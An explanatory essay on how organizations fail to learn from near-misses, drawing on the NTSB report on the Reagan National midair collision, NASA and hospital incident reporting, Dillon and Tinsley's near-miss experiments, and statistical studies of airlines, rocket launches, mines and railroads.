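NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* puts the FAA first in its statement of cause. It lists the agency's placement of the route so close to a runway approach, its failure to review routes and data regularly, and its "failure to act on recommendations" to reduce the risk. The statement also lists the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear of the jet, the tower team's workload, and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of how far off their altimeters could be.

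The investigators made 50 new recommendations. Several are attempts to turn stored information into action:

- The FAA should define a "close proximity encounter" objectively and keep a public database of them.
- It should promptly tell everyone involved in a near midair collision or a serious collision alert.
- It should make sure that the annual chart reviews take place.
- The Army should find out why its helicopter pilots do not file reports and remove the obstacles.
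- An independent panel should examine the safety culture of the FAA's air traffic arm, where some staff told investigators they feared retaliation for raising safety issues.

The FAA restricted helicopters near the airport within two days of the crash. On March 14, 2025, about six weeks after the crash, the agency removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from the charts. The working group had first asked for the route to be moved almost twelve years earlier.

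People also began to interpret close encounters differently. On May 1, an airliner broke off its landing at Reagan National because an Army helicopter was climbing near the Pentagon. ARLnow reports that the two came within 0.4 miles horizontally and 200 feet vertically, and that the NTSB issued a preliminary report. This encounter fell inside the wider of the two radar thresholds. Before the crash, about 390 encounters a month had done so, and nobody was counting them.

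### NASA's own reporting channel

NASA accepted foam strikes for years before it lost Columbia, even though it had more experience with confidential reporting than almost any other organization. It had run aviation's national reporting system since 1976, and after Challenger it had opened an internal channel, the NASA Safety Reporting System, for its employees and contractors.

A confidential channel is useful mainly for telling managers what they don't already know. NASA's managers knew about the foam, so another report that it had hit the orbiter would have added little. NASA needed someone with the authority to insist on the original ban on debris strikes, and its safety office never had that authority.

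Staff asked openly for pictures of the wing during Columbia's last flight, so secrecy was not the problem there either. A reporting system that has to protect the sender's identity before passing on a report would have been a slow way to request the pictures, and the crew had 16 days between launch and reentry.

### Hospitals

American hospitals also collect incident reports, and the inspector general of the US health department has twice measured how much they miss. Both studies covered patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, from 2012, estimated that the systems recorded only 14% of the events that harmed these patients. Hospitals made few changes to policy or practice in response to the reports they did receive.

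Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) describes the follow-up. Investigators reviewed 770 patients who left the hospital in October 2018 and identified 299 harm events. They then asked the hospitals about 266 of these events. The hospitals had not recorded 49% of the 266, and it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16%.

That much higher figure is not comparable with the earlier 14%, because the second study also counted events that hospitals had found through other kinds of monitoring, while the first counted only incident reports. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* says that hospitals may have become better at recording harm, but describes the overall results as similar to those of more than a decade earlier.

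HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that staff often did not consider an event to be harm, or said that recording it was not standard practice. Many hospitals used narrow definitions of harm. If a ward regards a certain drug reaction as an ordinary part of treatment, its nurses will see nothing to report when the next patient has one, and the reporting system will not reveal that the ward's idea of what is normal has shifted.

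All of these events hurt a patient. Hospitals probably record an even smaller share of near-misses, which leave no injury to notice.

Few of the recorded events led to an investigation, and even fewer led to an improvement. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 recorded events to outside authorities, but that they had reported only five of those 15.

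Carl Macrae, who studies safety in aviation and health care, argued in *The Problem with Incident Reporting* (2016) that health care had copied the wrong part of aviation's approach. Hospitals had set up systems to collect large numbers of reports but had not developed the investigations that make reports useful. The inspector general's findings support this, although they suggest that hospitals had not fully copied aviation's collection of reports either. The Reagan National case weakens the contrast, because aviation had both the reports and professional investigators but did not investigate this route until people had died.

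Progress on the inspector general's own recommendations has been slow. One was for the agency that runs Medicare to have hospital inspectors prioritize the rule that holds hospitals accountable for patient harm. The agency neither agreed nor disagreed, and the inspector general's tracker lists the recommendation as closed in November 2025 without being implemented. The others are still open.

### From an archive to a working system

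A report can help only if someone has time to read it and compare it with others. Until shortly before the collision, the Army's aviation brigade near Washington had one full-time safety manager for five battalions. The manager spent half the time on flight safety, and only part of that on helicopters. The safety officer of the battalion that lost the helicopter was also a pilot, and about three quarters of his safety work was on ground safety. An airline typically employs several full-time flight safety staff.

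The tower's controllers had already identified the exact location and suggested a remedy, so more analysts would not have been enough. The controllers' group was informal and had no power to change anything. Someone has to be responsible for each hazard until it is fixed or a named person accepts the risk in writing. Otherwise, every office can answer the part of the question that its own rules cover, as the charting office did, and the hazard remains.

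The person responsible also needs authority to act. NASA's aviation system has no such authority, so its alerts work only when the recipient is willing to make changes. In the 2013 case, the tower's manager could propose a new route, but only a regional director could approve it.

Finally, the people involved need to hear what happened. According to research that the NTSB cites, pilots often don't report because they doubt that it will lead to any improvement. The Army's pilots gave investigators no reasons for not reporting, so we do not know whether this was one of them. The evidence is better for telling the other party to an event. Most helicopter operators near Reagan National did not know that their aircraft were setting off alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out.

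Giving feedback is harder when reports are confidential, because NASA cannot write back to people whose contact details it no longer has. It can still publish a general account of what changed. Airline programs know who reported, so they can reply directly.

### The warnings that somebody acted on

A defender of these systems could reply that we mostly hear about their failures. When someone acts on a warning and prevents a crash, nobody writes an accident report. After an accident, investigators who search years of files will usually find an earlier warning, as they did with the Shuttle's accepted anomalies.

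The Washington record partly supports this reply. From 2020 to early 2025, airliners near Reagan National received 13.9 automatic orders per 10,000 flights to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The national average was 21.7. The airport ranked 114th of 257, so an analyst working down the list would have looked at more than a hundred other airports first.

But this measure could not detect the danger on Route 4. The system does not issue these orders to airplanes descending below 900 feet, and airplanes landing on runway 33 crossed the route far lower than that. PSA required its pilots to report the orders but not the milder warnings they might receive closer to the ground. The controllers' proposal was better evidence than the ranking because it named the place. It also named two others, so the FAA could not have known which of the three would have a collision, but it could have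 marked all three at little cost.

The same files also contain successes. The NTSB's analysis gives one sentence to the helicopter operator that changed its procedures. The helicopter chart came from a near-miss at the same airport, when a Boeing 727 and a helicopter were cleared to take off at about the same time. The 727's captain abandoned the takeoff and stopped on the grass about 130 feet from the river, and nobody was hurt. The NTSB recommended a published chart of helicopter routes, and the first edition appeared in February 1986. People did learn from that near-miss, but almost 39 years later two aircraft collided on one of the chart's routes. The missing annual reviews mattered because the solution to one hazard had become part of another.

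The hospital studies are less open to the objection because the inspector general began with a sample of patients rather than a list of disasters. If hospitals had been acting on most warnings, the sample should have included many such cases, but it included few. However, the study relied on what hospitals could report in 2023 about patients discharged in 2018, and some hospitals may have made changes that nobody connected with a particular patient.

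## Experiments on how people judge near-misses

In October 1974, a captain misread a clearance and descended too early toward Dulles, but still landed. That December, another captain misread the same clearance in much the same way and hit a mountain. Thinking worse of the second captain's judgment only because of the crash is *outcome bias*, which means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew when making it.

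Researchers can measure this bias by describing the same decision to different people but varying the outcome. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University, with several colleagues, have used this method to study near-misses since the 2000s.

### The manager who got lucky

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate Chris, a fictional project manager responsible for launching an unmanned spacecraft. Because time is short, Chris skips a peer review and an investigation of a possible design flaw. Dillon, Tinsley and Peter Madsen retold the story in *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, a 2011 article in Harvard Business Review.

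Each participant read one of three endings. In the first, the spacecraft works. In the second, the flaw causes a problem soon after launch, but the sun happens to be in the right position and the spacecraft can still send back its data. In the third, the same problem occurs with the sun in the wrong position, and the mission is lost.

Participants rated Chris about as highly after the near-miss as after the success, and rated both clearly above the Chris who lost the spacecraft.

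The evidence supports almost the reverse. Readers of the first ending never learn whether the flaw was serious, so Chris may have been right to think it could wait. The second ending shows that the flaw was real and that Chris allowed the flight anyway. The third differs from the second only in the position of the sun, which Chris did not control. A careful rater should therefore judge Chris about the same in the near-miss as in the failure. A rater who looks only at the decisions would give all three the same low mark.

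The study did not detect a difference between the ratings it called "similar", but a larger sample might have found a small penalty for the near-miss. Raters had little reason to judge the decision by its outcome, because everyone read about the same shortcuts. In ordinary life, people can't always see how good a decision was, so a bad result is some evidence of bad judgment.

The NASA participants make the result harder to attribute to students' inexperience, since they worked for an agency that had lost two Shuttles after earlier flights landed safely with damage. If people like them write the performance reviews, a manager who takes a shortcut and avoids a failure will look as promotable as one whose project had no such problem. Dillon and Tinsley describe this as a lost chance for both the manager and the organization to learn.

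### A rover in a sandstorm

Rating someone else is different from taking a risk, so in the next experiments participants made their own decisions. They operated a simulated rover on Mars. Each morning they received a weather report and chose whether to drive on or wait.

According to the Harvard Business Review article, participants learned one morning that there was a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm, and that such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Driving therefore carried about a 38% risk of wrecking them. Half of the participants also learned that the rover had come through earlier sandstorms without damage. Three quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the other group.

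In the screens that Dillon and Tinsley published with the paper, both groups received the failure data, and the only addition for the near-miss group was a final paragraph saying that the rover had survived some storms. Reading about these storms, without experiencing one, was enough to change what most of that group did.

A skeptic could object that participants may reasonably have taken the paragraph about safe drives as a hint that driving was fine, since people assume that whoever gives them information thinks it relevant. The same happens at work, though. When a contractor tells a launch review that 24 flights have succeeded, the people in the room also take it as a reason to go ahead.

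### Felt risk and calculated risk

To explain the paragraph's effect, Dillon and Tinsley distinguish two things that people call risk. *Calculated risk* is the statistical probability of failure, here the 40% chance that a severe storm would wreck the wheels. *Felt risk* is how dangerous the drive seems. A nervous airline passenger who knows that a crash is very unlikely has a low calculated risk and a high felt risk. The rover's operators seem to have had a high calculated risk and a low felt risk.

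The researchers' analysis suggested that near-miss information made people feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Among other explanations, they had considered that the near-miss group might have reasonably lowered its estimate, since a safe passage is some evidence of safety. They speculated that felt risk comes from association, as when a sandstorm reminds people of earlier storms that did no harm, while calculated risk comes from applying rules.

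If that is right, the usual defense of the participants fails, because someone who still believes the chance of wrecking the wheels is 40%, and drives because it now feels lower, has not learned anything about storms.

But the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the choices. A participant who has just read a figure of 40% can repeat it when asked, whether or not they believe it, so an unchanged estimate may show only that they remember the number.

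An example shows how much a good reasoner would revise their estimate. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 75% chance that the engineers' 40% figure is right, and that otherwise the true figure is 5%. Before hearing about any earlier storms, this person should put the chance of a wheel failure at about 31%. The participant then learns that three earlier storms did no damage. The chance of that was 0.6³, or about 22%, if the engineers are right, and 0.95³, or about 86%, if the lower figure is right. The participant should now give the engineers only a 43% chance of being right, and put the chance of a failure at about 20%.

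So someone who doubted the official figure could sensibly cut the estimate by a third, but someone who fully trusted it should not change the estimate, because three safe passages would not be unusual luck at 40%. The participants probably included both kinds of people.

Because the choice to drive is all or nothing, a small change in estimated risk can produce a large change in behavior. If most people were willing to accept a risk of up to 25%, lowering their estimate from 31% to 20% would move nearly all of them from waiting to driving. The case that participants were irrational therefore rests on their unchanged estimates, since the gap between 75% and 13% does not settle the matter either.

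The difference between the two explanations matters to an organization because better numbers should help people only if they are miscalculating. If they calculate correctly and then act on a feeling, they will agree with the right figure when a manager shows it to them and drive anyway.

### Flood insurance and evacuation

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, tested the same idea in a more common situation than operating a rover, using two household decisions about hurricanes.

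In the first study, participants decided whether to buy flood insurance. Those who had information about an earlier near-miss were less likely to buy it. This was true both of people from the general population and of people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* calls the second group "professional risk experts", which may slightly overstate their expertise.

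In the second study, participants decided whether to evacuate before a hurricane, and the researchers varied the stated probability of damage. This tested whether people rely on past luck only when the odds are close, which could have explained the rover result. If so, the effect should have faded as the odds became clearly good or clearly bad, but it remained strong. ASIS International's *Prior Near Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011) quotes the researchers' conclusion that people who escape damage by chance make later decisions as if the situation were less risky.

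The insurance scenario is a better test than the rover game in one respect, because being uninsured isn't more interesting than being insured. In the rover game, a participant might drive on rather than wait a day for a sandstorm to pass simply because driving makes the game more interesting.

The house example is worse in another respect, because a house's history, unlike that of a rover picked at random, can reveal something about its own risk. A home that has stayed dry through three storms may stand on slightly higher ground than the flood map suggests, in which case its owner has learned something true about the risk of flooding. The researchers deal with this by defining a near-miss as an escape that happened by chance. A participant who accepts that definition has no reason to feel safer after a near-miss. Real homeowners are seldom told whether luck or higher ground kept their house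 dry, so they have to guess.

People's behavior in real hurricanes is less clear-cut. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina, and some residents left, but it struck North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter found no "cry wolf" effect when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. Having evacuated unnecessarily for Bertha played only a minor part in people's decisions about Fran.

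This doesn't contradict the experiments outright, because Dow and Cutter asked a slightly different question: whether a false alarm makes people distrust the next warning, rather than whether escaping harm makes them feel safe. But in both cases a storm looked dangerous and did no harm, and the real residents seem to have been influenced less by it than the participants who read about one in a scenario. The residents also had much more information, such as the new storm's track, their neighbors' plans and the orders from officials. A scenario with only a few facts probably exaggerates the weight of each.

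### A disaster that almost happened

In the experiments described so far, near-misses made people bolder. But a near-miss can also make people more cautious, as when someone who narrowly escapes a car accident drives more carefully for months. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) set out to explain why near-misses can have these opposite effects.

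They propose that people can interpret a near-miss in two ways. A *resilient near-miss* is one that people see as a disaster that did not occur, and so find reassuring. A *vulnerable near-miss* is one they see as a disaster that almost occurred, and so take as a warning. The labels depend on the interpretation, so the same event, such as a hurricane that weakens an hour before landfall, can be either.

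A very small change in wording can move people from one reading to the other. A homeowner might hear that three earlier storms left the house untouched, or might also hear that in the last storm a tree fell on the car next door. The house is equally strong and escaped the same storms in both versions, but the second adds a picture of what the harm would have looked like.

The researchers tested the two readings on household evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, with groups of people who had different amounts of real experience with the hazards. Across all of these settings and groups, people who read a near-miss as a disaster that had not happened underestimated the danger of the next situation and took more risk. This effect went away, and people took more precautions, when the description emphasized how close the disaster had come.

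In another hurricane experiment, published in 2016, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew of a harmless near-miss protected themselves less than either people who knew of no near-miss or people whose near-miss came with a visible sign of damage. The last two groups were about equally cautious, so mentioning the damage appears to cancel the false reassurance of a near-miss without adding much alarm.

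This result is discouraging for anyone who circulates near-miss reports to make staff more careful. A poorly presented report makes them less careful, and even a well-presented one may have no effect. People's responses also fall short of the statistical standard, under which signs of damage can justify more worry than before.

The oil-drilling scenario most closely resembles the work of the organizations whose accidents we know in detail. In October 2002, before the Columbia accident, a piece of foam hit one of the space shuttle's boosters. NASA's tank specialists could have described this as a strike that the vehicle survived, or as a piece of foam that would have hit the orbiter if it had come off slightly differently. Both descriptions are fair, but the specialists' conclusion that the risk had not changed fits the first.

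It is still uncertain how the wording affects people's choices, and the researchers' explanation has changed over the years. In 2008 they wrote about felt risk in general. Dillon has since proposed that a near-miss changes how bad people expect the consequences to be, but not their view of the likelihood. The 2016 experiment pointed to optimism. People's appetite for risk was the same whatever they had read, but reading about a harmless near-miss made them more optimistic, and the more optimistic ones took fewer precautions. These explanations are compatible but distinct. Because the researchers measured optimism but did not manipulate it, people may also have reported feeling optimistic because they had already decided to stay put.

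Some people may also tend toward one interpretation of a near-miss, however it is worded. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire meant to measure this tendency as a personal trait. Its developers started with 21 items and tested them on 298 people recruited online. If the trait is stable, people in an organization could be given the same description of an incident and still disagree about what it meant.

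### What might correct the bias

In one version of the Chris study, the researchers kept the story the same but told a separate group of managers and contractors that they would have to justify their ratings to upper management. According to the Harvard Business Review article, this group judged the near-miss as harshly as others had judged the failure. Having to justify their ratings apparently made them look for reasons, and the only ones in the story were the skipped investigation and the missing review.

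This is the most encouraging result in the series, because the intervention is cheap and brought people's judgments fully in line with the evidence. But the history of aviation reporting gives reason for caution, since pilots kept quiet for fear of punishment. If a company marks managers down as severely for near-misses as for failures, they will have good reason to hide their near-misses.

The two lessons can be partly reconciled. Chris deserved the same low mark for skipping the investigation whether or not the spacecraft worked perfectly. A company that reviewed how decisions were made on all its projects, including the successful ones, would not need to penalize anyone for the near-miss itself. It would also catch shortcuts that have not yet had any visible effect, which it would never find by reviewing only near-misses. Such reviews are expensive, and few organizations want to spend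 time on projects that went well.

A different approach is to change what staff hear before anything happens. In *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014) considered whether an organization's messages could help its people recognize near-misses. A later article, *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, hypothesized that a climate for safety, which roughly means that staff believe their organization cares about safety, helps observers recognize near-misses.

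The reasoning is plausible, since people who expect trouble look harder at a result that seems fine. But such a message may not help much. Recognizing a near-miss is only an early step, and the controllers at Reagan National did recognize theirs. A message also has to compete with everything else an organization communicates, as NASA's promise after Challenger to treat the Shuttle as experimental had to compete with its launch schedule.

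Telling people that a project is especially important may make them examine a near-miss more closely, because so much is at stake. It may equally make them reluctant to be the one who delays the launch.

Dillon argues that giving the public facts about cost and probability may not be enough to make them act, because people who have experienced different near-misses will judge the same facts differently. Someone who has sat out three storms unharmed may also need to hear what damage a fourth could do. This advice follows from the felt-risk explanation. If people were instead revising their estimate of the probability, it would be the wrong remedy, because they would need better evidence about how often storms do damage.

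### The replication record

Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, proposes an explanation of the effect that has run into problems. Kirshner starts from the view that people take risks after near-misses because of *base-rate neglect*, in which they attend to the particulars of the case, such as the last storm, and overlook how often storms do damage in general. The four studies draw on construal-level theory, which holds that people think about near things concretely and about distant things abstractly. Concrete thinking gives more weight to particulars, so it should make the neglect worse. One remedy would be to have people consider a decision as if from a distance.

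Findings behind construal level theory, which underlies this work, have since replicated poorly. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (SIPS, 2025), a presentation at a conference on improving psychological science, covered repeats of 20 published studies, each with two and a half times as many participants as the original. Nineteen failed to replicate. The average effect was a correlation below 0.10, so it accounted for less than 1% of the differences between people.

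Calderon and colleagues (2026) report a second, even larger test in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*. They assigned 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions to one of four experiments, on distance in time, in space, between people and in likelihood. FORRT's *The role of feasibility and desirability considerations*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the result as a failure to replicate one of the theory's founding studies. The researchers also found a flaw in the outcome measure, because the more abstract answers differed from the concrete ones in how pleasant they sounded.

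The failures undermine the construal-level account of when base-rate neglect gets worse, and any training course based on it. Base-rate neglect itself does not depend on construal-level theory. None of this work tested near-misses, and Kirshner's studies were not necessarily among the 20.

They are also a reason for some caution about the rest. Dillon, Tinsley and their colleagues worked in the same period as the construal-level researchers and used similar tools, mainly short written scenarios and questionnaires. Their main finding has more support than a single striking result would, since it appeared in studies of spacecraft, insurance, evacuation, cruises and oil wells, and among NASA staff as well as students. But nearly all of those results come from one group of collaborators, who wrote the scenarios and chose the measures, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement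 between independent teams would be.

### From volunteers to organizations

The stakes in these studies were small. Dillon and Tinsley described payoffs to the students in one version of the rover task, so some of them had something to lose, but no participant had a real launch date to meet or an inquiry to face if the rover was wrecked. It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Real danger might make people more alert to the role of luck, while real schedules and budgets might make them more willing to accept a reassuring interpretation.

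The professionals in the samples were also mostly doing tasks outside their jobs. NASA employees and contractors rated a fictional colleague from a short description, and the people with an interest in natural disasters decided about insurance for a house that was not theirs. An engineer who could examine the eroded O-ring, think for a week and argue with a colleague might well do better. The near-miss in the experiments was also easy to find, because the researchers had written it into the text. At work, someone first has to notice that luck, such as the position of the sun, prevented a failure.

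Each participant also made only one judgment, about one lucky escape or a short run of them. Normalization of deviance takes years and many decisions, each of which shifts the baseline. The experiments support the claim that a single step in that process is easy to take. Because they did not follow the same people through repeated decisions, they cannot show whether such steps would accumulate over a series like the 24 shuttle flights before Challenger, or whether people would grow more uneasy as the escapes added up.

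Tinsley has written that dysfunctional leadership is sometimes to blame when organizations ignore near-misses, but that more basic psychological factors also contribute. The experiments make a good case for the psychological factors, since they show that people can mistake a lucky escape for a success even without a bad manager. They don't establish how much this contributes to failures in real organizations, where reviews, rules and rivalries can correct an individual's mistake or spread it. For evidence on companies, members of the same group used airlines' safety records, according to the McDonough School of Business.

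The obvious next step is to study groups. The question that most needs an answer, which Dillon raises, is which interpretation prevails in discussion when some decision-makers have had a resilient near-miss and others a vulnerable one. Thiokol's engineers and managers may have been divided in this way the night before Challenger's launch.

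## What industry records show about learning from small and large failures

Some researchers have followed whole industries for years to test whether companies that have failures have fewer of them afterward. These companies had real schedules and budgets, unlike the volunteers who read about hurricanes and rovers. But the researchers did not assign failures at random, so when a company improves after an accident, they must still show that the accident caused the improvement.

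### Near-misses that looked dangerous

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, three of the researchers behind the experiments, also tested their ideas on the safety records of US airlines from 1990 to 2007. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (2016) used a fixed-effects Poisson regression, a method for analyzing counts of rare events that compares each airline with its own record. This removes the effect of lasting differences between airlines, such as one carrier's better training, but not of everything that changes from year to year.

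Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near-misses in which the possible danger was obvious. They did not improve after near-misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

In Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, Madsen describes two conditions for learning from a near-miss. The event has to belong to a category that people in the industry recognize, and they have to know that such events have caused accidents before.

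The researchers use Southwest Flight 1455 as an example of what happens otherwise. On March 5, 2000, its pilots made a steep, fast approach to a short runway at Burbank, California. The plane crashed through a 14-foot metal fence, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station. Pilots called this kind of approach a "slam dunk". Earlier ones had ended safely, and this one probably would have too on a longer runway.

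The airline results match the laboratory finding that people take a near-miss as a warning only when they can see how close the disaster came. Another possible explanation is that near-misses that look harmless may often be harmless. If a category of event has never led to an accident, an airline could fix every cause of it and still have as many accidents as before. The airline would then seem to have learned nothing, when there was little to learn. The Burbank crash shows that some harmless-looking landings were dangerous, but an example chosen after a crash cannot show how many.

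### Why varied failures teach more

In *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002), an airline executive describes two accidents the airline had within a year. In one, a pilot decided to take off without de-icing the plane. In the other, mechanics forgot to put the drive covers back on the engines, and both engines lost oil in flight. The accidents seemed unrelated, so the airline looked for deeper causes and found that both the pilot and the mechanics had been hurrying because the company emphasized leaving on time so heavily. If both accidents had involved pilots who skipped de-icing, the airline might simply have blamed the pilots.

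Haunschild and Sullivan tested whether varied failures generally teach more. They studied 310 US airlines from 1983 to 1997, which had 1,346 accidents and incidents between them. An accident involved death, serious injury or substantial damage. An incident was a lesser event that affected safety or could have done so, which makes it the nearest thing in these records to a near-miss. The researchers sorted the causes into 23 categories and measured their variety with the formula

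H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an airline's causes that fall into category i. An airline with four pilot errors scores 0. An airline with four causes from four different categories scores 1.39.

The outcome was the number of accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, which averaged 4.07. The researchers controlled for each airline's size, age and profits, the number and severity of its recent events, and the industry's accumulated experience. They counted events from the previous three years and gave the older ones less weight.

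An airline whose past events were one standard deviation more varied than average went on to have about 1.7 fewer events per 100,000 departures. An airline with one standard deviation more past events, whatever their causes, went on to have only about 0.2 fewer. Once the researchers took variety into account, the number of past events no longer had a detectable effect. The effects of number and variety are hard to separate, because airlines with many events also tend to have many kinds of event. Still, the result suggests that an organization that keeps having the same small failure, as NASA did with its O-rings, may learn little from the repetition.

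The benefit of variety was strongest in airlines that flew few types of aircraft and did not appear in the large major airlines. Airlines with mixed fleets improved as the whole industry gained experience. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that this is because regulators put more pressure on these airlines, or because the airlines are more likely to have departments that analyze the industry's data.

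When the researchers looked at incidents alone, airlines with a greater variety of past incidents had fewer incidents later. This suggests that companies can learn from small failures. It doesn't show that they had fewer disasters as a result, because the researchers counted only small failures in the later period too.

### How quickly the lessons fade

Rocket launches are useful for comparing failure with success because a failed launch is hard to hide. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) studied more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. They used logistic regression to estimate how the chance of a failure changed with an organization's past successes and failures.

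Organizations that had failed were less likely to fail again, but researchers found little significant learning from past successes. The size of a failure influenced how well organizations learned from it, and strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* reports that they learned poorly from near-misses and small failures.

Madsen and Desai also estimated that after a year, an organization retained 89% of what it had learned from a failure but only 34% of what it had learned from a success. If those rates stayed constant, the organization would lose half of what it had learned from a failure in about six years, and half of what it had learned from a success in about eight months.

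Desai explains that a failure makes a company search for solutions and makes its executives more open-minded (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010). The researchers cite NASA, which conducted a far more thorough investigation of the foam strike that destroyed Columbia than of the harmless one three months earlier.

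Madsen found that learning from accidents faded faster in American coal mines. His *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009) examines whether organizations learn differently from rare disasters and common minor accidents. According to BYU, where Madsen works, a fatal accident reduced the likelihood of another by about 85%, but the effect faded to nothing after five years. If a mine's annual chance of a fatal accident was normally 10%, it would fall to 1.5% and then climb back to 10%. Madsen recommended that mines pay more attention to learning from minor accidents, which happen often enough to provide reminders.

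At the rate Madsen and Desai estimated, a launch organization would still retain more than half of what it had learned from a failure after five years, whereas the mines had retained nothing by then. Neither figure is likely to hold for organizations in general.

Any such decay is a problem for companies that become safer, because they go longer between disasters. A company that has a disaster every five years, and takes five years to forget each one, always retains some of the lesson. If it improves to one disaster every ten years, it will spend half its time with none of the lesson left.

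### Drug companies that changed back

Fading memory may be only one reason companies return to their old ways. Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler (2015) argue in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* that a serious error leads a company to focus on safety and neglect other goals for a while, such as efficiency and innovation. Pressure to return to those goals then builds up.

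Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?* describes a study of 146 pharmaceutical firms from 1997 to 2004. After a serious error with a drug, the company ran more extensive clinical trials and published more articles about the results. Later the press and the public lost interest, and the absence of another such failure gave the company a false sense of security. Launching new products or cutting costs then seemed more urgent.

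Unlike the studies of airlines and mines, this one measures how much attention companies gave to safety, not how many people they harmed. A company that has found and fixed the fault in its testing might reasonably run fewer trials afterwards, but it would look as if it had forgotten what it learned. University of Texas at Austin's *Study examines why organizations repeat big mistakes* (2016) claims that organizations "across all industries" go through these cycles, but the research covered only drug companies over eight years.

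Later work has focused on the timing of learning. Desai and Madsen (2022), in *Take Your Time?*, returned to launch vehicles to study how the timing of an organization's activities affects what it learns. *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors* (2024) models the cycle of learning and forgetting and finds that a delay in responding to one serious error affects how well the organization learns in later cycles. This finding follows from the model's assumptions and does not show how companies behave. Neither study directly tests learning from near-misses, so the airline study, whose data end in 2007, is still the best test of it in this group.

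### Railroads and other people's accidents

A company can also learn from accidents at other companies. Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, studied this in the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. They related each railroad's accident costs per mile operated to its own and other railroads' experience of both accidents and ordinary operations.

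The result depended on whether a railroad's accident rate was close to its *aspiration level*, the rate it regarded as satisfactory. Railroads far from that level benefited less from their own experience and more from that of others than railroads near it did. Dahlin and Baum interpret this to mean that companies refine what they already do when results are about as expected, and search more widely when they are not.

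So a railroad could keep learning without a crisis, but mostly from its own operations. This is a problem if its next accident is of a kind that only other railroads have had. Haunschild and Sullivan give an example from aviation. Investigators of the Air France Concorde crash in 2000 found that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995, and that Air France had not made them.

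Dahlin and Baum point out in *My Accident or Yours?* that companies don't have to rely on copying each other, because an outside agency can investigate an accident and make recommendations, or study patterns across the industry and persuade regulators to change the rules.

### How a study can find learning that never happened

The statistical method behind several of these results may be faulty. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tested it on simulated data, in which an organization made 1,000 attempts at a task and failed at random about 1% of the time. The organization never learned, so a sound method should have shown no learning. In most of the simulations, the standard method wrongly indicated that past failures had made later ones significantly less likely.

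The standard method predicts an organization's next result from its total successes and total failures so far. Suppose a rocket company succeeds 80 times and then has its first failure. Until that failure, its total of past failures stays at 0 while its total of successes grows from 0 to 80. The same pattern repeats between later failures, so for any given number of past failures, the next failure always comes when the total of successes is highest. In the regression, successes therefore appear to make failure more likely, and past failures appear to make it less likely.

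*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* names the launch, railroad and airline studies as having used similar models. It does not show that their results are wrong, because each study made adjustments that may have reduced the problem. The launch study is the most likely to have the problem, since it used running totals of both successes and failures. Haunschild and Sullivan counted only the previous three years, which is close to the remedy the critics recommend. Their main finding also concerns the variety of causes rather than the number of failures.

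The critics then applied a different method to about 111,000 American liver transplants from 1989 to 2011. When a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient's risk of dying within a day at the same center was about 0.7 percentage points higher than the normal risk of just over 1%. Earlier deaths among the previous ten transplants made no clear difference. This method tests for quick learning by a whole transplant center, so it could miss improvement by one surgeon or a change in procedure that took a year.

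A simpler error can also create false lessons. Suppose 100 airlines each have an average of three incidents a year. The number varies by chance, and no airline ever learns anything. Three changes in the records could still look like changes in safety:

| What happens | What the records show | What changed in the airlines |
|---|---|---|
| About eight airlines have a bad year, with six or more incidents | Their average falls from 6.6 to 3 the next year | Nothing |
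| A new monitoring system detects a third more incidents | The average rises from 3 to 4 | Nothing |
| Half the airlines average 2 incidents and half average 4, and half of the worse group closes | The average falls from 3 to 2.7 | The survivors are no safer than before |

The bad-year example is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of an unusually high or low result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The same thing happens after good years. About five of the 100 airlines would have no incidents in a given year, and those airlines would average three the next year. A researcher who did not allow for this would conclude that airlines learn from failure and become complacent after success, which is very close to what Madsen and Desai reported.

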